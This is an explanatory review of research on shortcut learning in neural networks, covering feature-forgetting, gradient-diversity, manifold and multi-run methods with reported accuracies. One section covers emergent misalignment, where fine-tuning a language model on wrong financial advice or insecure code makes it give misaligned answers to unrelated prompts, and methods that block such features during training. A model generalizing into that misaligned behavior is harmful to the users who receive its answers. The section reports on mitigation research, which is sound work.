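Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested where in a network shortcuts arise. They divided each of four image networks into six blocks and planted a shortcut in nearly all the training images. They then measured how much of the resulting error disappeared when the lower blocks came from training on clean data, adding one block at a time. No single block explained the whole effect, and the location varied with the dataset and the network. For digit watermarks on CIFAR-10 photographs, the second and third blocks of a small vision transformer accounted for about 80% of the effect. For gender in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for roughly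 60% in all four networks.

These measurements make SIFER's success on CelebA harder to explain. In ResNet-18, the layers below the point where SIFER attached its auxiliary network accounted for only about 7% of the gender effect. One possible explanation is that the auxiliary network computes gender in its own layers from lower-level information, so SIFER may suppress that information before the main network combines it into a shortcut. There is also some evidence for using early layers. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) uses an auxiliary classifier to reweight examples while one network learns from another. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the classifier moved to deeper layers. But Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods aimed at particular layers need to be chosen for each dataset and network.

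Tiwari and Shenoy rely only partly on the second assumption. Because the simple feature may be the right one, they use validation accuracy to choose how much to erase. They argue that SIFER should do at least as well as plain training, since the search can choose no forgetting. This argument applies only to data like the validation set. A network that uses the digits in the collages scores 100% on in-distribution validation data, so erasing them cannot raise validation accuracy. To make the photograph the target, they needed validation images with randomized digits, and creating those requires knowing which feature is unwanted.

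The BAR result with in-distribution validation is surprising because none of the validation images contradict the shortcut. Backgrounds in real photographs are probably harder to recognize than MNIST digits, so a network that also uses the person in the photograph can do better even on familiar scenes. Out-of-distribution validation data still added more than 6 points.

### Using another model to define the unwanted feature

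Instead of choosing a layer, Vasudeva and colleagues identify unwanted features with a separate model that is too small to learn the task well. They first train this simple model on the labels. They then train the final model with a penalty on the information its predictions share with the simple model's predictions, once the label is known. If M is the final model's predicted class, S the simple model's and Y the label, the penalty estimates the conditional mutual information

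I(M; S | Y) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_{m,s} p(m, s | y) log [p(m, s | y) / (p(m | y) p(s | y))].

Suppose that 90 of 100 waterbirds appear on water and that the simple model gets only those 90 right. If the final model makes the same ten mistakes, the waterbirds contribute 0.33 to the inner sum. If it gets all 100 right, they contribute nothing, because the simple model's answer no longer helps predict the final model's. If the penalty were not conditioned on the label, it would also penalize agreement that comes from both models being right.

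Under complete correlation, the formula can miss that two models both rely on the shortcut, because their conditional mutual information is zero whenever both classify every training image correctly. The version used in training can still distinguish such models because it replaces the predicted classes with a smooth function of the predicted probabilities, so differences in confidence affect the result. On synthetic data with one linear and one banded coordinate, both fully predictive, this was enough to make a small network use both coordinates. However, the signal should fade as both models become certain of every training example.

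Vasudeva and colleagues also checked their assumption that spurious features are simple. A linear model classified the colors in Colored MNIST with 100% accuracy but distinguished digits 0–4 from 5–9 with only 86.6%. On Waterbirds, a shallow image network reached 78.4% accuracy on backgrounds and 60.4% on birds. The penalty was less effective on CelebA, which they attribute to a smaller gap in accuracy between the two features, with 88.3% for gender and 84.3% for hair color.

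With the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.3% on Waterbirds and from 57.4% to 74.8% on CivilComments, but average accuracy fell by more than 8 points on both. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 75.3%, only 2.5 points above the 72.8% that Puli and colleagues got by tuning plain training. All the settings were chosen using validation data with group labels.

The simple model has to be the right size. On Waterbirds, a shallow network worked better than a linear model, which could not recognize the backgrounds, and better than a ResNet, which could also learn about the birds. A theorem for a linear model shows what happens when the simple model does find the shortcut. Suppose the data have one shortcut with noise of standard deviation σ₂ and d intended features with noise σ₁, each less informative than the shortcut. A simple model that can use only one input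 picks the shortcut. If the conditional mutual information may not exceed ½ log(1 + c²), and the limit is tight enough to matter, the best weights satisfy

|w_intended| / |w_shortcut| = σ₂ / (c√d σ₁).

The shortcut's relative weight approaches zero as c does. But if an intended feature were the most informative input, the simple model would use it, and the same penalty would make the final model rely on it less.

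Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, use an ordinary trained network to find the shortcut and then remove it from the images. They freeze the trained network B and train an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn each image x into an edited image x′. For a uniform vector of class probabilities u, the autoencoder minimizes

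λ_rb‖B(x′) − u‖² + λ_rec‖x′ − x‖².

The first term makes B's class prediction as uncertain as possible, and the second keeps the edited image close to the original. A new network, the explorer, learns the labels from the edited images while the autoencoder continues to train. Once the explorer performs well, it can join the frozen networks, and the process can repeat until a new explorer can no longer fit the training set. Niu and colleagues found that two models were usually enough.

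Editing the images makes the changes visible and removes the need to decide which layer holds the shortcut. On colored digits, the autoencoder recolored the digits but kept their shapes. On real photographs it mostly added noise or blur, around the contours of faces in CelebA and in the surroundings in BAR. Accuracy on BAR rose from 49.91% to 69.51%, though Tiwari and Shenoy list this result among those that used out-of-distribution validation data. In a CelebA task to detect heavy makeup, accuracy on images that contradict the gender shortcut rose from 33.75% to 64.06%.

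Niu and colleagues also tried a more obvious way to get a different solution, which was to train one network's internal features to differ from another's. The networks still used only color, because a network can represent the same information in many ways.

They call the shortcuts "temporarily" disabled because they do not regard simple features as bad. When nothing is known about the test conditions, they recommend combining the original network's features with the explorer's.

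### Blocking directions inside a language model

Researchers have applied the same idea to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. A model that gives bad advice only about money and a generally harmful model can fit a dataset of wrong financial advice equally well, so the training examples don't distinguish them, as with complete correlation.

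Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted solution from the model's internal activations during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. The method first uses interpretability tools to find directions in the activations that correspond to an unwanted concept. If v is such a direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

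h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The result has no component along v, so the model cannot use that direction at that point to reduce its training loss and has to fit the data in another way. Casademunt and colleagues reported that this method reduced misaligned responses about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of removing directions completely. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. To choose which features to block, they compare the original model with a copy that has already become misaligned, and keep features that pass two tests. Strengthening a feature in the original model must cause misaligned answers, and reversing the change in the misaligned copy must reduce them. They then fine-tune the original model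 again and add the loss

λ Σ_k max(0, z_k − z_k^base)²,

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here z_k is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and z_k^base is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The loss is zero unless training strengthens a blocked feature. A mirrored term covers features that misalignment weakens.

The main experiments blocked 20 features at layer 20 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary fine-tuning on wrong financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of the general test prompts, compared with none for the original model. Blocking the features with a moderate penalty lowered the rate to 21%. A much stronger penalty lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers above the blocked one resulted in 3% misaligned answers and almost no added incoherence. The model still learned to give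 wrong financial advice.

Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned on other kinds of bad behavior, including wrong medical advice and insecure code. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six domains, while success on the training task fell by about 4% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty gave a better trade-off than four alternatives, including steering the model's activations during training and penalizing any change in its outputs, but they did not compare it with concept ablation fine-tuning. Blocking randomly chosen features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all, so it was important to choose the features with causal tests.

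These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers above the blocked one, so those layers were not needed to get around the penalty. Replacing the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment, which indicates that the harmful signal was already present at that layer. When they repeated the feature search on the newly misaligned model, they found other layer-20 features that could influence its behavior. Blocking these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during extended training.

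## Training predictors with orthogonal input gradients

Spectral decoupling and the feature sieve change how one network learns. Another approach trains several predictors at once and penalizes them when they respond to the same changes in the input. If one predictor relies on the grass in the cow photographs, the penalty pushes another to use a different feature to label them. This approach doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut before training, but someone has to choose among the predictors afterwards.

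### Local independence training

An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, so most methods for training diverse ensembles reward different predictions on the training data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* that this reward works against accuracy, because two predictors cannot give different answers to the same training example and both be right. The reward also does not encourage predictors to differ away from the training data, where differences matter most if the data change.

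They defined diversity by how the outputs of two models, f and g, change when the input changes slightly. Let x_g be the point within a small distance ε of x where g is largest. The models are locally independent at x if f(x_g) = f(x) for every sufficiently small ε, meaning that the change that raises g the most has no effect on f. A penalty can be derived from this definition in three steps.

1. For small ε, the fastest way to raise g is to follow its gradient, so x_g ≈ x + ε∇g(x).
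2. A first-order expansion of f then gives f(x_g) − f(x) ≈ ε∇f(x) · ∇g(x). This is zero when the two input gradients are orthogonal.
3. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the gradients leaves the cosine of the angle between them, which the models cannot lower by shrinking their gradients. Squaring it penalizes opposite gradients as much as aligned ones.

The squared cosine also determines the mutual information between the changes in f and g when small Gaussian noise is added to the input. The correlation between these changes equals the cosine, so their mutual information is −½ log(1 − cos²). This is zero for orthogonal gradients, 0.14 for a cosine of 0.5, and grows without limit as the gradients become parallel.

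For predictors f_1, f_2 and so on, the full loss is

Σ_m E[−log p(y | f_m(x))] + λ Σ_{l≠m} E[cos²(∇f_l(x), ∇f_m(x))],

where E is the average over the training data. The first sum makes every predictor fit the labels, and the second makes each pair locally independent. Ross and colleagues called this local independence training. It grew out of a 2018 paper by three of them that, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts, looked for the largest set of distinct but accurate models for a dataset and found that ordinary gradient descent tends to recover the simpler ones.

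### Tests on small datasets and hospital records

Ross and colleagues first used two-dimensional points with large gaps between the clusters, so that several boundaries could separate the classes perfectly. Two networks trained from different random starts learned almost the same boundary. With the penalty, they learned clearly different ones, even when λ was small. Negative correlation learning, which rewards different predictions on the training points, either had no effect or reduced one network to guessing, except in a narrow range of settings. Within that range, it changed the boundaries among the training points but not how they extended beyond them.

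The next experiment used five standard classification datasets, each split in two ways. One split was random, and the other, the outward split, used the half of the points closest to the center of the data for training and the points farther out for testing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for a plain ensemble with different random starts, local independence training, and the best of the other ensemble methods on the outward split.

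| Dataset | Random split, plain | Random split, penalty | Outward split, plain | Outward split, best other method | Outward split, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

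The penalty helped substantially on two of the five outward splits and made little difference on the other three. On ionosphere, the correlation between the predictors' errors fell from about 1 to 0.2. The scores are for whole ensembles, so they involve no oracle selection. But Ross and colleagues chose λ and the number of predictors using validation points from the same outer region as the test points. A designer who does not know how the data will change could not do this.

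In a larger experiment, models predicted hospital deaths using data from 1,053,490 intensive care visits. With all the data, the penalty made no difference (the score was 0.750 with and without it), and validation always chose the weakest λ tested. With only 1,000 training examples, the penalty raised the score from 0.684 to 0.711, while the best alternative reached 0.697. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or selectively sampled datasets leave more ways to fit the labels, and that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same one.

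High creatinine is a sign of kidney failure, but ordinary networks associated it with a slightly lower risk of death, which puzzled the clinicians. These networks had relied instead on blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney failure. When Ross and colleagues trained two locally independent networks, one of them associated high creatinine with higher risk. With a shortcut, one would likewise want a second predictor to use a feature that the first had ignored.

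### Many small classifiers on shared features

Teney and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty independently, with simplicity bias as their target. They reasoned that plain training already finds the simplest predictor, so a set of predictors that differ from it must include more complex ones. Their predictors are small classifiers g_1, g_2 and so on, which all receive the same features h = f(x) from a shared extractor f. The loss is

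Σ_i R(g_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇g_i(h_k) · ∇g_j(h_k),

where R(g_i) is the usual training loss of classifier i, h_k holds the features of training example k, and each gradient is that of the classifier's highest class score with respect to h.

A Taylor expansion shows why this should make predictions differ on new data. For an input with features h near those of training example k,

g_i(h) ≈ g_i(h_k) + (h − h_k) · ∇g_i(h_k).

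The first term is nearly the same for every classifier because the training loss makes them all fit the label. The penalty makes their gradients differ, so their predictions should separate as h moves away from h_k. The penalty need not conflict with training accuracy, because it acts on the slope of each function and leaves its value free to match the label.

Unlike the squared cosine, the dot product can be negative, so orthogonal gradients do not minimize the penalty. Classifiers can also reduce it by shrinking their gradients. Teney and colleagues tried cosines, normalized gradients and several more elaborate measures, but none worked better. Training the classifiers one after another worked much worse than training them together. In sequential training on the collages, each new classifier relied on another pixel of the digit and never on a different block.

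### Results on collages, BAR and PACS

On the four-block collages, the predictors were small fully connected networks that took the pixels directly, with no shared extractor. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best predictor on each block, chosen separately for each test set by oracle selection.

| Predictors trained | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
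| 32 without the penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

Training with the penalty produced predictors for every block, which plain training did not. The best predictor on photographs still scored about 8 points below what the same architecture reached when only the photographs were informative. Larger sets of predictors mostly did better, partly because many of the predictors still relied on the easier blocks. The predictors also specialized. The one that was best on house numbers scored 79.3% on that block and about 51% on digits and photographs. Since the labels are completely correlated with all four blocks, these results are strong evidence that the penalty can make networks learn features that plain training ignores.

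The results on photographs are less clear. For BAR and PACS, Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on features from a frozen, pretrained image network. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the PACS figures are averages over the four held-out styles.

| Predictor evaluated | BAR, plain | BAR, penalty | PACS, plain | PACS, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single predictor | 62.0 | 64.4 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
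| All 64 combined | 63.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Best predictor (oracle selection) | 64.9 | 67.1 | 82.9 | 84.2 |

Only the last row uses oracle selection, but test data also influenced the other rows. Teney and colleagues chose λ for BAR on the test set and used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the feature extractor for PACS.

The typical predictor on BAR improved too, which spreading predictors out does not guarantee. Teney and colleagues explain that plain training produces predictors at the simple end of the range, so spreading them out makes them more complex, and more complex predictors happen to do better on BAR. They do not expect this on every dataset. Simpler penalties did nearly as well. The best predictor reached 67.0% with either spectral decoupling or a penalty on the size of the input gradients, against 67.1% with the diversity penalty. The combined predictions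 were about a point better with the diversity penalty. On PACS, the best predictor improved by 2.4 points on cartoons, 1.4 on art paintings and 1.1 on sketches, and did not improve on photographs.

### The case for reporting the best predictor

Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection by arguing that learning a good predictor and identifying it are separate problems. A score that depended on a particular selection rule would reflect the quality of both the predictors and the rule, and it would not account for better rules invented later.

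They also argue that the comparison with methods that train a single model is fairer than it looks. Researchers tend to publish a method only if it improves test accuracy, so published methods have already been selected on the test set. An earlier review of methods for datasets like PACS found that they lost their advantage over plain training when they could not be tuned on the test domain. Its conclusion, however, was that every method should come with a selection rule.

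Comparing best scores remains a problem even when both sides get the same number of attempts, because the best of 64 scores depends on their spread as well as their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so widening the spread from 0.5 to 1 percentage point raises the expected best score by more than a point, whatever the predictors have learned. On PACS, the penalty widened the spread and produced both better and worse predictors.

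To check that the best predictor had not scored well by chance, Teney and colleagues took the one that did best on the art paintings in PACS and used it to detect horses and people in VLCS, a different collection of photographs. The area under the ROC curve was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for the best plain predictor and at most 0.763 with the other penalties. This supports their view that the selected predictor had learned something useful, although the test covered only two kinds of object.

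### Orthogonal gradients can encode the same feature

Two predictors with orthogonal gradients can still use the same features. Suppose two inputs are both positive for one class and both negative for the other, and two linear models have gradients (0.2, 1) and (1, −0.2). These gradients are orthogonal because their dot product is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. On the point (1, 1), the models output 1.2 and 0.8, so both are correct, but each uses both inputs. Rotating both gradients further by the same angle keeps them orthogonal, and both models stay correct on this point until each mixes the inputs almost evenly. The squared cosine between the gradients is zero for all these pairs, so minimizing it does not favor the pair in which each model uses a single input.

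Redundancy is a further problem with images, because one feature usually covers many pixels. In the 16 × 16 pixel collages given to the small networks, the digit took up 64 pixels. Predictors that each used a different one of these 64 pixels would have exactly orthogonal gradients, but all would fail once the digit no longer matched the label. This helps explain why Teney and colleagues needed so many predictors.

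In high dimensions, gradients can be nearly orthogonal by chance. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. A color photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the average is about 0.0003, and the angle is typically within about a degree of 90. Suppose two linear models share a component s in their gradients, and each adds its own random component ten times as long. The cosine is then about 1/101 and its square about 0.0001, close to the minimum. But if real images vary along s and never along the random components, the two models respond identically to every difference between real images. The Taylor argument fails here because h − h_k has no component in the directions where the gradients differ.

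Yunis notes a similar problem with orthogonal vectors in general. They can share their large entries and differ only in many small ones. For example, two vectors might both have one entry of 10, while their other 10,000 entries are all 0.1 in one vector and all −0.1 in the other. Their dot product is 100 − 100 = 0.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested the penalty of Teney and colleagues with only two predictors. Their images placed a zero or one above a seven or nine, and both digits predicted the label. They tried the penalty on raw pixels and on the output of a small convolutional network, with five random starts each. The predictors made almost no use of the harder digit when the settings were chosen to keep accuracy high, and learned neither digit well when accuracy was allowed to fall. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute these failures to the many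 ways gradients can be orthogonal while encoding the same information. They were comparing the penalty with their own method, and they acknowledge that the penalty might need more predictors. However, two predictors failed to separate the features even though the images contained only two planted features.

### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions called the data manifold. Ross and colleagues had already pointed out that gradients can be orthogonal in directions that leave the manifold even when the predictors agree everywhere on it. In their example, the data lay on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The ordinary penalty barely changed the predictors' boundaries on the surface, but comparing only the parts of the gradients along the surface made those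 boundaries as different as possible.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, developed this idea for images. They found that projecting the gradients onto the manifold before comparing them made small networks too hard to train, so they added a milder penalty,

‖proj(x, ∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where proj(x, v) is the part of a vector v that lies along the manifold at x. The penalty is zero when a predictor responds only to changes that natural images could undergo. To compute the projection, they learned the manifold from unlabeled images, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of largest variance, or a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Training then combines this term with the ordinary loss and the squared-cosine penalty.

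In visualizations of the gradients, predictors trained with the squared cosine alone each responded to one or a few isolated pixels. Predictors trained with both penalties responded to coherent regions of the image, even though the fully connected networks had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbors. The table gives the average of the best accuracies on the four collage test sets, again with oracle selection.

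| Training method | Predictors | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 62.5 |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0 |
| Dot product | 8 | 64.2 |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 71.9 |
| Dot product | 128 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine, on-manifold | 8 | 76.2 |
| Squared cosine, on-manifold, then fine-tuned | 8 | 84.8 |
| Training on data from each test setting | – | 85.5 |

With the manifold term, eight predictors did better than 1,024 did without it, and four were enough to cover all four blocks. Performance declined with more than 24 predictors, which matches an estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent ways. Fine-tuning closed most of the remaining gap. In this step, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad assigned each pixel to the predictor with the largest gradient there. For each predictor, they then replaced the pixels not assigned to it with values from random images and continued training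 without the penalties.

The dot-product penalty with eight predictors averaged 73.7% in the earlier paper but 64.2% in the later one. The later experiments used smoother, contrast-adjusted images and a different small network, so the penalty's success seems to depend on details like these.

The improvement also required extra information, because Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad learned the collage manifold from unlabeled training and test images. The four blocks vary independently in the test images, but their classes always change together in the training images. The manifold model could therefore learn from the test images that a digit can change while the photograph stays the same. This may account for part of the gain, which a designer without images from the changed source would not get.

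### Results on tissue images and visual questions

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors in images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of a network supplied with the dataset. Plain training reached 68.4% on the test hospital, while the best of 12 classifiers with orthogonal gradients reached 74.6%. Projecting the gradients onto the manifold raised this to 81.6%, and fine-tuning and combining the best classifiers raised it to 82.5%. The direct projection that had failed on small networks worked well with linear classifiers.

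These figures come from one of ten supplied networks, and it was among those that gained the most. Across all ten, the full method added between 0.9 and 15.1 points, with an average of 6.8, and orthogonality alone added 2.6. Since the features were frozen, the gain shows that the original network had computed useful features that its classifier did not use. All these results use oracle selection. The best classifier for one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best for another, although labels for 1% of the test images would have been enough to rank the classifiers reliably.

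They also applied the method to GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. On yes-or-no questions with uncommon answers, the accuracy of the best of three predictors rose from 66.5% to 72.5%, and the predictors tended to focus on different parts of the image. When they used the full range of questions, accuracy on uncommon answers did not improve (35.6% before and 35.2% after).

### Costs and later uses

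The penalty contains gradients, so training on it requires second derivatives. Ross and colleagues reported training times about 1.5 times those of an ordinary ensemble. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 496 for 32 predictors to 4,560 for 96. Small classifiers on shared features keep the computation manageable, and Teney and colleagues ran all their original experiments on a laptop. For a linear classifier, the input gradient is its weights, so training needs no second derivatives.

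As Pagliardini and colleagues point out, classifiers that share a frozen extractor cannot recover a feature that simplicity bias has already removed from it. Training the extractor along with the classifiers would not help, because it could copy the same feature into several channels and let each classifier use a different copy. The classifiers' gradients would then be orthogonal even though they relied on the same information. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad exclude joint training for this reason.

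*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) provides an outside test with full-size networks. The researchers trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Local independence training scored 78.2%, and a plain ensemble 78.1%. Their own method, which also pushes input gradients apart, scored 78.0% when it pushed equally in all directions and 80.5% when it pushed hardest along the directions in which the training images vary most. Making gradients different was therefore not enough to improve robustness, and the directions in which they differed mattered, as the on-manifold results would suggest. Part of the gain may come from relying less on directions in which the images vary little, since changing the initial assumptions about the weights to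 reduce that reliance raised the plain ensemble to 78.7%. Training took about three times as long as for a plain ensemble. The experiments did not include a planted shortcut.

Recent work has used related ideas for other purposes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes misaligning input gradients as an early way to make ensembles resist adversarial inputs, but it makes corresponding layers of different models orthogonal instead. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) drops the penalty and, after training, selects accurate models whose explanations give different weight to the input features. The resulting ensembles did best in most of its tests with added noise or shuffled feature values.

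The most closely related method is in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), which trains 32 output heads with orthogonal weights on frozen features. If the heads are linear, orthogonal weights are equivalent to orthogonal gradients with respect to those features. On a frozen language model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, orthogonality improved the detection of posts with shuffled words from 0.825 to 0.881 without lowering topic accuracy. The method detects these posts from disagreement between the heads, so the experiment shows that orthogonal heads make different predictions on unfamiliar data. It does not test whether any head would still predict correctly after a shortcut fails.

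## Collecting different features over several training runs

Retraining the whole network may produce features that a frozen extractor lacks, and a designer can then combine the features from different runs. The simplest version changes only the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Other versions give more weight to examples that earlier networks got wrong, or restrict the inputs, weights or representations that a new network can use.

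### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and joined their last hidden layers into one long representation. They froze this representation and trained a linear probe on it for each of three other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and iNaturalist 2018 (photographs of plant and animal species). The table gives accuracy in percent.

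| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 | 90.6 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 | 92.1 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 |
| Four trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 93.1 |
| Ten trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 | 93.8 |

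On ImageNet itself, the wide network did slightly better than ten separate ones. But on iNaturalist, the ten networks gained almost 12 points over a single ResNet-50, while the wide network gained less than one. Separate training was essential, because when Zhang and Bottou trained several ResNet-50s as a single network, it relied almost entirely on one of them, and their ImageNet accuracies differed by as much as 73 points.

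A short argument explains why the gain appears mainly on new tasks. Let C(Φ) be the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach on the training distribution using the representation Φ. Adding features cannot raise this loss, because the classifier can give them zero weight. If two runs both reach the lowest loss that any representation allows, then

C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C(Φ₁) = C(Φ₂),

so joining the representations is no help on the training distribution. These equalities need not hold for other data. Suppose one network recognizes cows by their horns and another by their legs. If every cow in the training photographs shows both, the two networks are interchangeable there, but they differ on photographs where the grass hides the legs.

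A single run may drop one of the two features, because once the network uses the horns, the legs no longer reduce the training loss. Two experiments support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a little weight decay raised a network's accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 probe on the same network from 49.7% to 29.2%. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during one run with a large learning rate and tested them on new classes with only one or five examples each. The joined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot, so the run must have found useful features and later lost them.

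Fine-tuning can also lose features. Zhang and Bottou's joined representation did poorly when they fine-tuned it on the new task, but did well when they fine-tuned each network separately, joined the results and trained only a final linear classifier.

However, using different seeds does not remove simplicity bias, as Shah and colleagues found when their ensembles failed. Different seeds help when several features are about equally easy to learn, so that chance decides which ones each run learns. The probes also used labeled examples from the new task to pick out the useful features, and a designer may not have such examples.

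### Bonsai

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) describes Bonsai, a method that steers later training runs toward features that earlier runs missed.

1. Train a network normally, and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from scratch to minimize its average loss on whichever of these groups has the higher loss.
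3. Divide the examples again according to the new network's answers, add the resulting groups to the list, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Train a final network with one output head for each earlier network. Each head learns to reproduce that network's predictions, so the shared layers have to represent the features of all of them.

Colored MNIST shows why step 2 works. Color agrees with the label in about 85% of the training images, so the first network uses color and gets the other 15% wrong. A second network that also used color would get every image in that 15% group wrong. Shape agrees with the label in about 75% of the images in both groups, so a network that used shape would have a much lower loss on the worse group.

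After two rounds of Bonsai, Zhang and colleagues froze the combined representation and trained a classifier on it. Plain training reached 35.6% accuracy on the test images, because color was still the better predictor in the training data. Six methods designed for test data that differ from the training data, including invariant risk minimization and spectral decoupling, reached between 68.4% and 70.4%. A network trained without color reached 72.1%. Bonsai had therefore made shape available, but another method was needed to make the classifier use it. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using the test images.

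Freezing the representation helped because these methods do not reliably keep a network using the intended feature. Zhang and colleagues also started each of the six methods from a network that used only shape, and further training shifted it back toward color. Spectral decoupling moved away from the correct solution even on the frozen Bonsai representation.

Zhang and colleagues criticize methods that assume the second-easiest feature is the right one. They changed the noise in Colored MNIST so that shape predicted the label better than color did. One such method, Predict then Interpolate, dropped from 70.9% to 51.0% accuracy. With the Bonsai representation, which keeps features from every round, plain training reached 71.7%, and the six other methods reached between 71.9% and 84.0%.

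On Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, plain training reached 66.6% accuracy at the test hospital and Bonsai reached 78.2%. Bonsai also reduced the standard deviation across five runs from 9.8 points to 2.6. The settings here were chosen using data from the training hospitals. The networks from the two separate rounds scored 66.6% and 73.2%, both below the combined network. A third round lowered the final accuracy to 72.9%, because its features were weaker and the final network had to represent them too.

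Zhang and Bottou later repeated this test with networks trained from different random seeds. A network trained to reproduce the outputs of two ordinary networks scored 66.9%, far below the 78.2% from two rounds of Bonsai. Joining the representations of 20 ordinary networks gave 76.5%, so Bonsai achieved a similar result with much less computation.

Bonsai depends on the mistakes of earlier networks, and under complete correlation the first network may make none. Zhang and colleagues say that no further rounds are needed then, because the first network is already a solution. On the MNIST-CIFAR collages, however, that solution would rely on the digits.

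### Feature-augmented training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why the success of methods like invariant risk minimization can depend on which features a network has already learned. They analyzed a small convolutional network on data with one intended feature and one shortcut that was more strongly correlated with the label. Plain training learned both features at once, but learned the shortcut faster at every step. In this model, a strong invariance penalty only selected among features the network had already learned. Applied from the start, it prevented the network from learning either feature. After enough plain training, it strengthened the intended feature and weakened the shortcut, but if plain training had barely learned the intended feature, the penalty weakened it further.

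Their method, feature-augmented training (FeAT), also divides the examples by whether the network classifies them correctly, but it keeps training the same network. In round k, a new linear classifier w_k learns on top of the shared layers φ, with the loss

max_i L(w_k ∘ φ; A_i) + λ Σ_i L(w_i ∘ φ; R_i).

A₀ is the whole training set, and each later A_i contains the examples the network got wrong in round i. The first term trains the network to learn features that work on the worst of these sets. R_i contains the examples it got right in round i, and the second term keeps the earlier classifiers accurate on them, so the shared layers do not lose the features those classifiers use. The final classifier is the average of all the w_i. The experiments used a version that stores only the sets and classifier from the latest round.

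Training for too many rounds can undo the benefit, as these accuracies on Colored MNIST show.

| Images | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 85.1% | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| Images the previous round got right | – | 88.1% | 43.8% |
| Test images | 11.1% | 70.6% | 10.1% |

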